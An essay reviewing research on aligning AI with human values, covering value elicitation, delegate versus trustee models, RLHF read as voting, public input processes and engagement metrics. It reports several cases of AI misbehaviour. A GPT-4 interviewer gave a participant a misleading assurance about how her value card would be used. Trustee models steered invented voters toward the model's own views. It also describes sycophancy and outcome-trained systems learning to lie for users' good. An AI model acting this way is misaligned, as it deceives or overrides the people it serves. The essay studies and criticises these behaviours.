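Defenders of preferences have good replies, the best known being that an AI should satisfy the preferences the woman would have if she knew more and thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution and describe how a system might approach it. The system would assume that people reason sensibly but have limited time and attention, so it would give more weight to decisions made after long thought than to snap ones. It would then discount some of the evenings the woman spent with the chatbot when she was tired, without needing a theory of friendship.

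A familiar objection to correcting people's preferences is that somebody has to decide which ones need correcting. Edelman and colleagues add that choosing what to ask people also requires such judgements, because there are infinitely many pairs of options to ask about. For example, a researcher might test whether someone values integrity by asking whether she would tell a hurtful truth or keep a burdensome promise, but he would pick those questions only if he already knew what integrity was.

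Correcting a person's preferences also doesn't determine whether an assistant should serve a music pupil's tastes from before her lessons or after them, since both may be equally well informed.

Another reply appeals to preferences about preferences. The woman wants to talk to the chatbot but also wishes she wanted it less. This seems to capture what is wrong with a compulsion while leaving the judgement to her. But such a wish can come from social pressure too. A boy who wishes he didn't want to dance may have absorbed his classmates' contempt, and one can't tell whether to trust his wish without knowing why he has it.

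Some critics object that a thicker account of values lets designers covertly build in their own ideals. Edelman and colleagues answer that preference methods already contain hidden assumptions about what matters, and that it is better to state them. They compare a thick model to a grammar, which constrains sentences without dictating what anyone says. Stated assumptions are easier to dispute, but the two methods may not make equally many. Someone running a survey on which of two options people prefer has to accept their answers, while an interviewer looking for values can reject an answer as a slogan.

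### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord and colleagues tested their procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, on a sample of 500 Americans representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The procedure starts with a question someone might ask ChatGPT. Participants could pick a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, a parent's question about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or a question about what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

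A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. People tend to reply with rules or slogans, so the chatbot also asked about choices they had made themselves, the good a rule was meant to protect, or someone they admired. One participant first wrote that the girl would be committing murder. When the chatbot asked about a hard decision of her own, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college. She said she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself at the time, and that her faith had matured since then. The chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

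She objected that this should apply only to Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone, and asked again. She repeated her condition, and the chatbot submitted the value, apparently without changing the card. The assurance was misleading, because her card went into a shared graph meant to guide ChatGPT's answers to other people. This looks like the smuggling that critics worry about, because she believed that one religion is true, but her card recommends that people follow whichever religion they have.

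In the next step, participants judged which values were wiser. One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. This can be because it clarifies what the other was really about or because it balances the other with something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. In the homework case, they agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain, since both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity is more effective at producing it. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because these are different goods.

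Wherever a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and labelled it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The values and arrows form the moral graph. To find the winning values, they used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that is itself strongly supported. Suppose ten people judge A wiser than B, and ten judge D wiser than A. A simple vote count would tie A and D, but PageRank ranks D first because the arrow to D comes from A, which has support of its own.

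### What the trial found

The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent produced a card. After the researchers merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. In the part of the graph about religion, the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT would consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience.

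To see whether people accepted such results, the researchers showed each participant their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. Eighty-nine per cent agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also describe this figure as the share who thought the final graph was fair, and as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winner ahead of their own. Edelman and colleagues later described it as agreement that both the process and the output were fair. The first wording fits the question best, since participants were judging three cards and not the whole graph. The figure is still impressive for a set of questions chosen to be divisive.

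The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues admit that a convincing story might sway people. A harder test would also give participants stories of the opposite move.

The researchers also hoped the method would find expertise without anyone naming the experts. In 60 of the abortion conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging, though it concerns only one value, which about 13 of these participants expressed. Participants were also as likely to choose a card from a different question as one from their own, at about 38 per cent each. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as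 evidence that the values generalise, but it could also mean the cards are vague enough to fit anything.

They didn't train a model on the graph in this study, so the trial tested whether people recognise and accept a statement of their values, but not whether they would like an assistant trained on the graph.

### Serving her wishes or her interests

Even with a good record of someone's values, developers must decide what an AI should do when that person asks for something that seems bad for them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) borrow political theory's distinction between delegates, who do what the people they represent say they want, and trustees, who use their own judgement about what is good for those people. Edmund Burke promised to act as a trustee in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774.

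The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters and then asked four language models to vote for them. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no, for example on a scale from 0 to 100 in each of six five-year periods. The researchers combined the six scores for each option:

$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

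Here *u* is the score for a period, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose a yes vote gives scores of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 over six periods, while a no vote gives 60 in each. If α is 1, the totals are 390 for yes and 360 for no, so the trustee votes yes. If α is 0.5, the totals are about 97 and 118, so it votes no.

On issues where experts broadly agree, trustees that gave weight to the long term mostly moved towards the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. On contested issues, they moved towards the model's answers when it wasn't representing anyone. With GPT-4o, agreement with those answers rose from 63 per cent to 83. The change was largest for the invented Republicans, whose votes matched the model's answers 19 per cent of the time under a delegate and 62 per cent under a trustee. For Democrats, agreement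 fell slightly, from 92 per cent to 86.

The encouraging result on issues with expert consensus is weaker than it looks, because every model already agreed with the experts on all of them. A trustee that deferred to evidence would have voted the same way as one that followed its own opinions. There were also no real voters to ask whether the trustee had served them well. The finding on contested issues is more robust, and it counts against treating "long-term interests" as a neutral target. The larger models drifted more than the smaller ones, so greater capability may not fix the problem.

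Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want an AI to aim at outcomes rather than approval. They would let the user choose the goal, and would judge a business plan by whether the business survives. One of their reasons is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. People say they want accurate answers, but they often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

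Kazeev and Phan see that this invites paternalism. Patients are more likely to stick to a treatment when it is presented with exaggerated confidence, so a system trained purely on outcomes would learn to lie to people for their own good. They propose making competence the objective and treating accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints, so that the system may not lie however much good the lie would do. It may still choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor does.

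This rules out the worst kind of paternalism but leaves a lot of room for the kind that Fulay and colleagues found, because a trustee can be completely honest and still emphasise the considerations that favour its own politics. Fulay and colleagues recommend telling users when a system is acting as a trustee, and asking their permission would also make sense. Often the assistant could also ask what the person wants. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, a user wants to live healthily, and her assistant finds out whether she cares about vitality and joy in exercise before it starts optimising her test results. That respects her wishes and her interests better than guessing at either, though it won't help when she has heard the advice and still wants the crash diet.

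### What one person's values leave out

A system could represent someone's values perfectly and still harm other people. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a model that faithfully helps a user win votes for her party and, under competitive pressure, produces campaigns so persuasive that they damage everyone's ability to work out what is true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a utility function can represent a user's concern for others by giving some weight to their utility. But how well this protects other people depends on how much she cares about them. If a plan benefits her by 5 and harms her neighbour by 20, and she gives his losses a weight of 0.1, the plan still has a net value of 3 to her.

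Another problem is that people adapt what they want to what is available to them, as Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued. A woman whose family never let her study may sincerely say that she doesn't want to. More information might not change her mind, because she may already know her options. Interviewing her about her values wouldn't necessarily help either, since the interview would ask about choices she made under the same restrictions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant would need some way to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes in what people value, and they don't think anyone has an obvious way to do this. If the assistant overrules her, it acts as a trustee, with the problems that brings.

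There are also goods that people can only have together. Edelman and colleagues use the example of schools, where political pressure has focused attention on test scores. Voters and parents choose among ways of raising scores, and none of the options reflects a shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens. A tutor that served each family's stated choice would help every child get better scores but leave that wish unmet. The woman with the chatbot has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If she wants a group of friends who meet every Friday, her assistant can keep her Fridays free, but she will have nobody to meet if her friends' assistants have filled theirs with things each friend likes slightly more than an evening alone.

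## How democratic procedures set an AI's values

The woman and her friends could get their Friday evenings by voting on a rule for everyone's assistants. A vote can commit a whole group at once, which separate assistants can't do, and it gives a poor member as much say as a rich one. Those are good reasons to let the public choose what AI systems serve, but the many ways to hold a vote can give very different results.

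### Equal votes and unequal results

In the market for computing time, the investor bought 100 of the 190 units. Under equal welfare weights, each of the ten people would have got 19 units, so tutoring would have got 171. Suppose the ten instead vote on whether to use all the machines for tutoring or all of them for the portfolio tool. Tutoring wins by nine votes to one and gets all 190 units.

This leaves the pupils only slightly better off than an equal split would, and the investor much worse off. Suppose the pupils take 21 units each and leave her one, since logarithmic utility makes having nothing infinitely bad. Compared with an equal split of 19 each, each pupil gains ln(21/19), or about 0.10, so the nine of them gain about 0.90 in total. The investor loses ln 19, or about 2.94. The pupils would still win the vote, because a ballot records which option someone prefers but not how much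 she cares.

Political equality rules out giving the investor ten votes, but it doesn't determine which procedure to use, because other procedures treat the ten people just as equally. If each person gets a voucher for 19 units, tutoring gets 171 again. If they draw one voter's name from a hat and let her decide, the investor has a one in ten chance of getting everything. If they require unanimity, the investor can block any plan she dislikes, and so can each pupil.

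The pupils aren't safe under majority rule either. If anyone may propose any division, six people can vote to split all 190 units among themselves, about 32 each. The four who got nothing can then offer 40 units each to two of the six and keep 27.5 each, and this plan also wins six to four. Another majority can overturn that plan, and the cycle can continue without end. Anyone can end up in the minority, and only something that doesn't depend on the majority's goodwill, such as a right to a minimum share, would protect her.

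### What Arrow's theorem rules out

These circular majorities are an instance of a more general problem. Arrow's theorem, which Korinek and Balwit cited as a reason to settle for a partial ranking, concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. It sets these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and its result is always consistent, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
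- If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of C.

Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all of these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

Democracy is still possible, and some voting rules are better than others. With only two options, majority rule meets every condition. It also works when people's opinions fall along a line. If users disagree only about how long a chatbot's answers should be, and each prefers lengths closer to her own ideal, the median user's ideal beats every other length in a majority vote. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. It wouldn't apply to a procedure that took into account how much each option benefited each person, but somebody would have to put all those benefits on one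 scale, the same problem that arose in comparing the investor with the pupils.

Another option is to give up one of the conditions, usually the third. AI developers already drop it when they train models on human feedback, whether or not they think of that training as an election.

### Training on comparisons as an election

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a score *u* to each answer so that the scores predict the raters' choices. They use the model of choice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described, with β set to 1:

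$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

Developers then train the model to give high-scoring answers. The formula assumes a single set of scores behind all the comparisons, but they come from many people who disagree, and the scoring model usually has no information about who made which choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to one of the others. The measure comes from an old voting rule in which candidates earn points on each ballot for every rival they beat.

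Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If A and B were the only answers, A would win with 60 per cent. With C included, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so its average win rate is 0.6. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its average is 0.7. B now ranks first, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B, and nobody ranks C first. Developers can therefore affect which answer wins by choosing which other answers to include.

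This isn't obviously a bad result, since B is everybody's first or second choice, while 40 per cent of raters put A last. But A's supporters can reverse it by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which lowers B's average to 0.4 and lets A win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this kind of incentive to misreport.

They also give an example in which the majority overrides people with far more at stake. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If four-fifths of the customers each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and the rest each gain 20, mentioning it benefits customers by 3.2 points on average. But four out of five comparisons go against mentioning it, so the chatbot learns to leave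 it out.

A better way of fitting scores can't fully solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that even unlimited comparisons don't always contain enough information to recover the average benefit. They don't think giving strong preferences more weight is always an improvement, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Developers could at least find out where people disagree. The researchers trained scoring models that produce a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested these on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which. An ordinary scoring model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so for only 13 per cent,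 but was about 2 percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness. However, these raters disagreed because they had different instructions, and disagreement between people with different values may be harder to deal with. Some developers discard such disagreement instead. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that alignment datasets filter out examples on which raters disagree, which removes the cases where a voting rule matters most.

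An election of this kind isn't necessarily democratic. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that either a panel of experts or the affected public could supply the judgements. The training technique determines how votes are counted but leaves open who should vote. Both are normative choices, and the counting method would affect the chatbot's poorer students.

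### How much a voting rule can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how badly a training method can serve its users on average. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a model could have achieved to the average utility it does achieve. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

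Each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and β again measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. If someone would pick the worst possible answer over the best 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6. Gölz and colleagues proved that when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

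which is about 2.34 for that β.

The proof relies on a population in which a few people care a lot and everyone else cares a little. For example, suppose 19 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The remaining 81 per cent get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from any other. The first group almost always chooses the special answer, but the second group chooses against it only about 61 per cent of the time because their preference is weak. As a result, every pair of answers splits the users evenly. The special answer is worth 0.19 to the average user and the others only 0.08, but nobody who sees only the pooled comparisons can tell which answer is special.

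Some methods do much worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues compared standard preference training with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. They considered both models that can adopt any answer and models that must stay close to their original behaviour, as developers normally require.

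| Method | Model can adopt any answer | Model must stay close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference training | Above 2.34 and at most about 5.5 for β = 4.6 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the compared answers are chosen in a correlated way |
| Nash learning | 2.34 for β = 4.6 | At most 2.34 for β = 4.6 |

The exponential result comes from a case with three answers. A large majority loves answer C, likes A a little and gets nothing from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Raters mostly compare A and B with C. B wins slightly more of these comparisons than A because of its few devoted supporters, so it gets a higher score than A. But the original model almost never gives answer C, and training can't move it far enough to change that. That leaves A and B, and the trained model gives B, which almost nobody wants. Direct preference optimisation,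 a popular shortcut that skips the separate scoring model, has the same problem.

These are worst cases, and the three-answer example needs a large mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can get when the two match. Their case for Nash learning is still strong, because its guarantee holds whether or not they match. But it guarantees only a good average, so some people could still be treated very badly.

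### Different answers for different groups

An AI provider can give different people different answers, an option that voters in most elections lack. If half of a model's users want one answer and half want another, giving everyone the same answer satisfies only half of them, while a model given each user's preference can satisfy everyone.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a training method that extends Gölz and colleagues' guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. Overlap makes this difficult because a retired coffee expert, for example, belongs to two groups but can receive only one answer. The method keeps a separate policy for each group, blends the policies for all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after each comparison.

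The researchers tested the new method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. In the group that each method served worst, average distortion was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under the new method. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning had raised the average by making some groups worse off than they would have been with no learning. The researchers chose the groups, based on traits such as age, gender and working from home, after looking at some of the data, and the method gives no separate guarantee to groups they didn't list.

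Another approach lets the groups form themselves. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026), each simulated agent has one person's priorities and a limit on how far it will compromise, and it links up with others close enough to agree. The result is several agreements instead of one, and nobody has to join an agreement beyond their limit. On data from two real surveys, people did substantially better than under existing methods, as measured by how close their agreement was to their original position. That advantage is partly built into the measure, since several agreements can be closer to more people than one can.

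People can each have their own answer about coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. But the people affected have to live with one rule about whether a model should help someone build a weapon, or how a court should use its advice.

### What companies have asked the public

The largest AI companies have begun to ask samples of the public about such rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, to vote on proposed rules or add their own.

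In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) turned participants' votes into a list of principles and trained a language model to follow it. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The two lists of principles partly overlapped. Participants chose which rules to support, but the researchers decided how to turn the votes into a constitution, and Anthropic decided what to do with it. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it reported adding one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

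After pilot studies with around 1,000 people, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the document and that the company adopted changes where they didn't. The company says no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but it wrote the document before the survey and made the final decision on which changes to adopt.

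A random sample of 1,000 people is large enough to estimate what most people think to within about 3 percentage points, but it is much less useful for learning what minorities think. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have about ten members in the sample, and in a worldwide survey many countries would have fewer.

Surveys also collect opinions that people may have formed hastily. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, was designed to help people deliberate first. Small groups in Britain wrote down their views on divisive political questions, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. The system predicted how each member would rank the drafts, used a voting rule to combine the predictions, and showed the group the winning draft. Members criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants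 preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups ended up less divided.

That is promising for finding common ground, but a statement everybody accepts may be vague, and an AI mediator's own values can affect how it words a compromise. The participants discussed British policy rather than an AI's behaviour, and nobody had to act on their statements. The researchers chose the questions and the voting rule. Participants in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial of the moral graph judged which values were wiser, but they also had no power to make anyone use them.

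The organisers of all these exercises learned what people think, which can improve a model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* goes further and presents public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used. But the public would have control only if it could make the company change its decisions, and nobody who took part in these exercises could do that.

### Whether a vote makes a target legitimate or correct

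Steingrüber and Baum distinguish two ways an AI's rules might be justified if a company let the public decide them. Democratic input might produce better rules than experts would, or it might make it legitimate to impose the rules even if they are no better.

The best-known argument that majority voting can produce correct answers is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, each voter has a 60 per cent chance of finding it, and voters judge independently. Then the majority in a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority in the group of 101 is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

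Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters are rarely as competent or independent as the theorem requires, although weaker versions of it exist. Experts could also vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, while supporters of democracy often start from doubt about whether moral questions have one. The argument is stronger on questions that people can answer from experience. Low-income students probably know more than an ethicist about whether they need to hear about grants, but their knowledge helps only if the procedure doesn't let everyone else outvote them.

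People disagree about what values an AI should have, and no company can justify imposing its model's values by proving them correct. Supporters of democracy therefore want to make the values politically legitimate by giving everyone affected a say. Otherwise, they argue, the people who write the rules would be coercing everyone else through the AI.

Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant, nobody has coerced her, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. If everyone needs that assistant to shop, she may well have been coerced. Whether an AI's values need democratic backing therefore depends partly on how much choice the market offers. This seems right for users, but it doesn't help people who never chose the system and can't switch to another, such as prospective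 tenants whose landlord screens them with an AI.

Steingrüber and Baum argue that even where people do need a say, somebody has to choose the voting rule, and people may reasonably reject that choice too. The ten people in the market would get different results from a majority vote, vouchers and a lottery, so the investor could accept that everyone is equal and still dispute the procedure. They could vote on the voting rule, but they would need another rule for that vote. They could also look for principles that everybody accepts, but these may be too few to govern an AI.

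Experts deal with moral uncertainty by weighting each moral view according to how likely it is to be true. Suppose they give a 70 per cent chance to a view on which some action is worth 1, and a 30 per cent chance to a view on which it is worth −10. The action's expected value is −2.3, so the AI shouldn't do it. Steingrüber and Baum think such a rule might justify the experts' choices without a vote. But the public could reasonably ask why only the experts' probabilities should count.

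Another objection is that a majority can be wrong about something important. Kazeev and Phan point out that ordinary people hold systematic misconceptions, such as underestimating how many of the world's children have been vaccinated, and that tolerance of bribery varies widely between countries. An AI that followed local opinion might repeat these misconceptions and help people pay bribes. They also doubt that negotiation would fix this, because people with bad values would bring those values with them. They would therefore exempt competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness from public preference, and let people disagree about everything else.

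This argument is persuasive about facts, because voting on how many children are vaccinated doesn't change the number. Kazeev and Phan also defend their minimum as what people want from an AI when they think about it. That defense appeals to public endorsement, which a survey could check. Lawfulness is a less secure limit on majorities, because in a democracy past majorities decided part of the law. Kazeev and Phan use the term to mean that rules should apply predictably and to everyone, and they don't claim that every law is just.

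Their minimum also wouldn't have helped the investor, because the nine pupils can take all 190 units without getting a fact wrong, telling a lie or breaking a law. To protect her, the ten would need a right to a share, and somebody would have to argue for that right on grounds other than its popularity. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that the public could say which considerations matter, and experts could add any it has missed or veto some of them. That could prevent some injustices if the experts recognise them better than the majority does, and if somebody can overrule the experts when they don't.

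## How companies replace values with measurable targets

Companies set most of their AI systems' goals without a vote. A social media company can't look up how much each user values each post, so it trains its system to increase something it can count. This is usually engagement, or measured use of the product, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Feeds are a good place to study the effects of this choice because researchers have changed what thousands of people see and then asked them about it.

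### From a wish for connection to quarterly revenue

Suppose the woman who wants to spend Fridays with her friends opens a social media app on Monday and again on Tuesday, looking for connection both times. On Monday she finds a message from one of them, arranges a dinner and closes the app after four minutes. On Tuesday nobody has written, and she scrolls through strangers' arguments for 50 minutes without connecting with anyone.

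In the chain of proxies that Edelman and colleagues describe, the feed's algorithm first records time spent, and by that measure Tuesday was more than twelve times as good as Monday. The company's managers look at daily active users, and she counts as one on each day, so the two days look the same to them. Advertisers pay for impressions, the number of times an ad appears on a screen. If she sees one ad a minute, she produces four impressions on Monday and 50 on Tuesday. Investors see the quarter's revenue, which includes the revenue from her 54 impressions and everyone else's, and nobody could tell from that figure that she wanted to have dinner with a friend.

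Everyone in the chain has a sensible reason to use summaries, since an investor can't read a billion posts. But pressure also runs down the chain. If investors want more revenue, managers want more impressions, and engineers look for product changes that increase them. Edelman and colleagues add that the usual corrections, regulation and democratic feedback, take years or decades, while the products change much faster.

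The company still gets some information about her values. If every evening were like Tuesday, she might delete the app, and the company would lose the revenue. Some kinds of engagement are also better evidence than others. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Someone has to decide how much each kind should count.

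Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used data on millions of Twitter users to estimate how likely a user was to value a tweet, given everything she did with it. They treated value as a hidden variable and tied it to observable behavior by assuming that a user who clicks "See less often" doesn't value the tweet. In the fitted model, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. This makes sense, because people reply to things that anger them and click on things to find out what they are.

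The method also relied on an assumption that is harder to justify, that the tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen were more valuable on average than tweets Twitter had sent out at random. If the algorithm had been good only at attracting clicks, the model would partly measure clicking instead of value, a risk the researchers acknowledge. A company can learn something about what people value from engagement data, but only by making assumptions that the data can't test.

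### Why companies reward what they can count

It would be better to pay a feed's designers for making users' lives go well, but nobody can write that contract. The parties can't list in advance every way a feed might help or harm someone, and a court couldn't verify whether users had grown closer to their friends. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves out things that matter because they are too hard to foresee or verify. People who write such contracts tend to base payment on what both sides can check, so an advertiser pays per impression and a manager gets a bonus for daily users.

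In a 1991 paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled how rewarding measurable targets affects a worker who has several tasks. The employer can measure some tasks better than others, and the worker divides her effort among them. A larger reward for a measured task increases her effort on it and, if the tasks compete for her time, reduces her effort on the others.

Suppose an engineer at the social media company has 40 hours a week to divide between increasing clicks and dealing with abusive comments, and the company can measure only clicks. On a flat salary she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she spends 20 hours on each, as her manager asked. If the company adds a bonus for clicks, every hour she spends on abusive comments costs her money, and she may put all 40 hours into clicks. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer can sometimes do best by paying no bonus, even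 for a task it can measure perfectly.

That solution relies on the engineer being willing to do useful work without a special reward. But a ranking algorithm does nothing about abusive comments unless its objective or its designers' rules cover them, so the company can't improve matters just by weakening the reward for clicks.

The result also holds only if the tasks compete. If removing abuse made people click more, a bonus for clicks would encourage the engineer to remove it. So whether an engagement target harms users depends largely on whether the posts that hold their attention are also the ones they value.

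### What an incomplete objective leads to

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about AI systems with incomplete objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). A person cares about *L* features of the world, and the system's objective mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each feature, and the objective always gives a higher score for more of each feature it mentions.
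- Every feature uses up limited resources, so at some point the system can have more of one only by accepting less of another.
- Each feature has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- The system keeps optimising the same objective.

If the system settles on a final state, every feature that the objective omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could still raise its score by reducing an omitted feature and using the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes.

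For example, suppose a feed has 100 slots for gripping posts and posts from friends, and the algorithm earns a reward only for gripping posts. The user's benefit is the logarithm of the number of gripping posts plus the logarithm of the number of friends' posts. If the feed starts with 20 gripping posts and 80 from friends, her benefit is about 7.4. As the algorithm adds gripping posts, her benefit rises to about 7.8 at an even split, then falls to 6.8 when ten friends' posts remain and 4.6 when one remains. In the company's early tests, while her benefit was still rising, the new objective would seem to work well for everybody.

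If her benefit depends on logarithms, it falls without limit as friends' posts approach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identified the conditions under which pursuing any incomplete objective for long enough makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Under other assumptions, the damage is limited. If her benefit depended on square roots, it would rise from 13.4 to a peak of 14.1, then fall to 10.

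The theorem is a warning about where optimisation leads if nobody interferes, but a company's engineers usually do interfere by adding rules, watching other measures and dropping changes that cause complaints. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do better if she can revise the objective while the system runs, or if the objective takes the whole state of the world into account. A feed also need not be near the point where more of one good thing means less of another, and a badly run one might have room to improve on both.

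### How people come to use what they don't value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that even a company that wasn't greedy and only wanted happy users would make mistakes if it gave them whatever they use most. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host kindly refills it, although the guest may have been hoping he would take it away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad, but the empty bowl alone doesn't show whether the guest wants more.

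In their model, a user decides either on impulse or by considered choice. On impulse, she reacts to the post in front of her. When she considers her choice, she looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Her considered preferences determine what counts as a benefit to her. After each post, she goes on to the next one on impulse with probability *p*. Otherwise, she considers whether to stay. By her considered preferences, each post is worth *v* on average until she has had enough, and after each post she still wants more with probability *q*. Each post also takes time she could have spent on something else worth *W*.

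Her visit therefore has two phases. While she still wants more, she gains *v* − *W* from each post, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. Once she has had enough, she keeps going until a post fails to catch her impulse. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each of them costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the two phases gives her expected number of posts *T* and her expected benefit *S*:

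$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both are zero.

Suppose a post is worth 2 to her, her time is worth 1 per post, and *q* is 0.9. The company then makes its posts harder to stop reading without making them any better:

| Chance that impulse carries her on (*p*) | Posts per visit | Benefit to her |
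|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A company that tracked only the length of her visits would think things were improving until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company changes only the pull on impulse, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves her with no benefit. In this example, that setting is a *p* of about 0.91, where she reads 20 posts.

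If the company had instead made its posts interesting for longer, raising *q* to 0.95 and leaving *p* at zero, she would also read 20 posts, but she would gain 20. A company that measures only the length of her visit can't tell these cases apart. This is another form of the problem with revealed preference, where nine evenings with the chatbot were consistent with both a sensible person and a perverse one.

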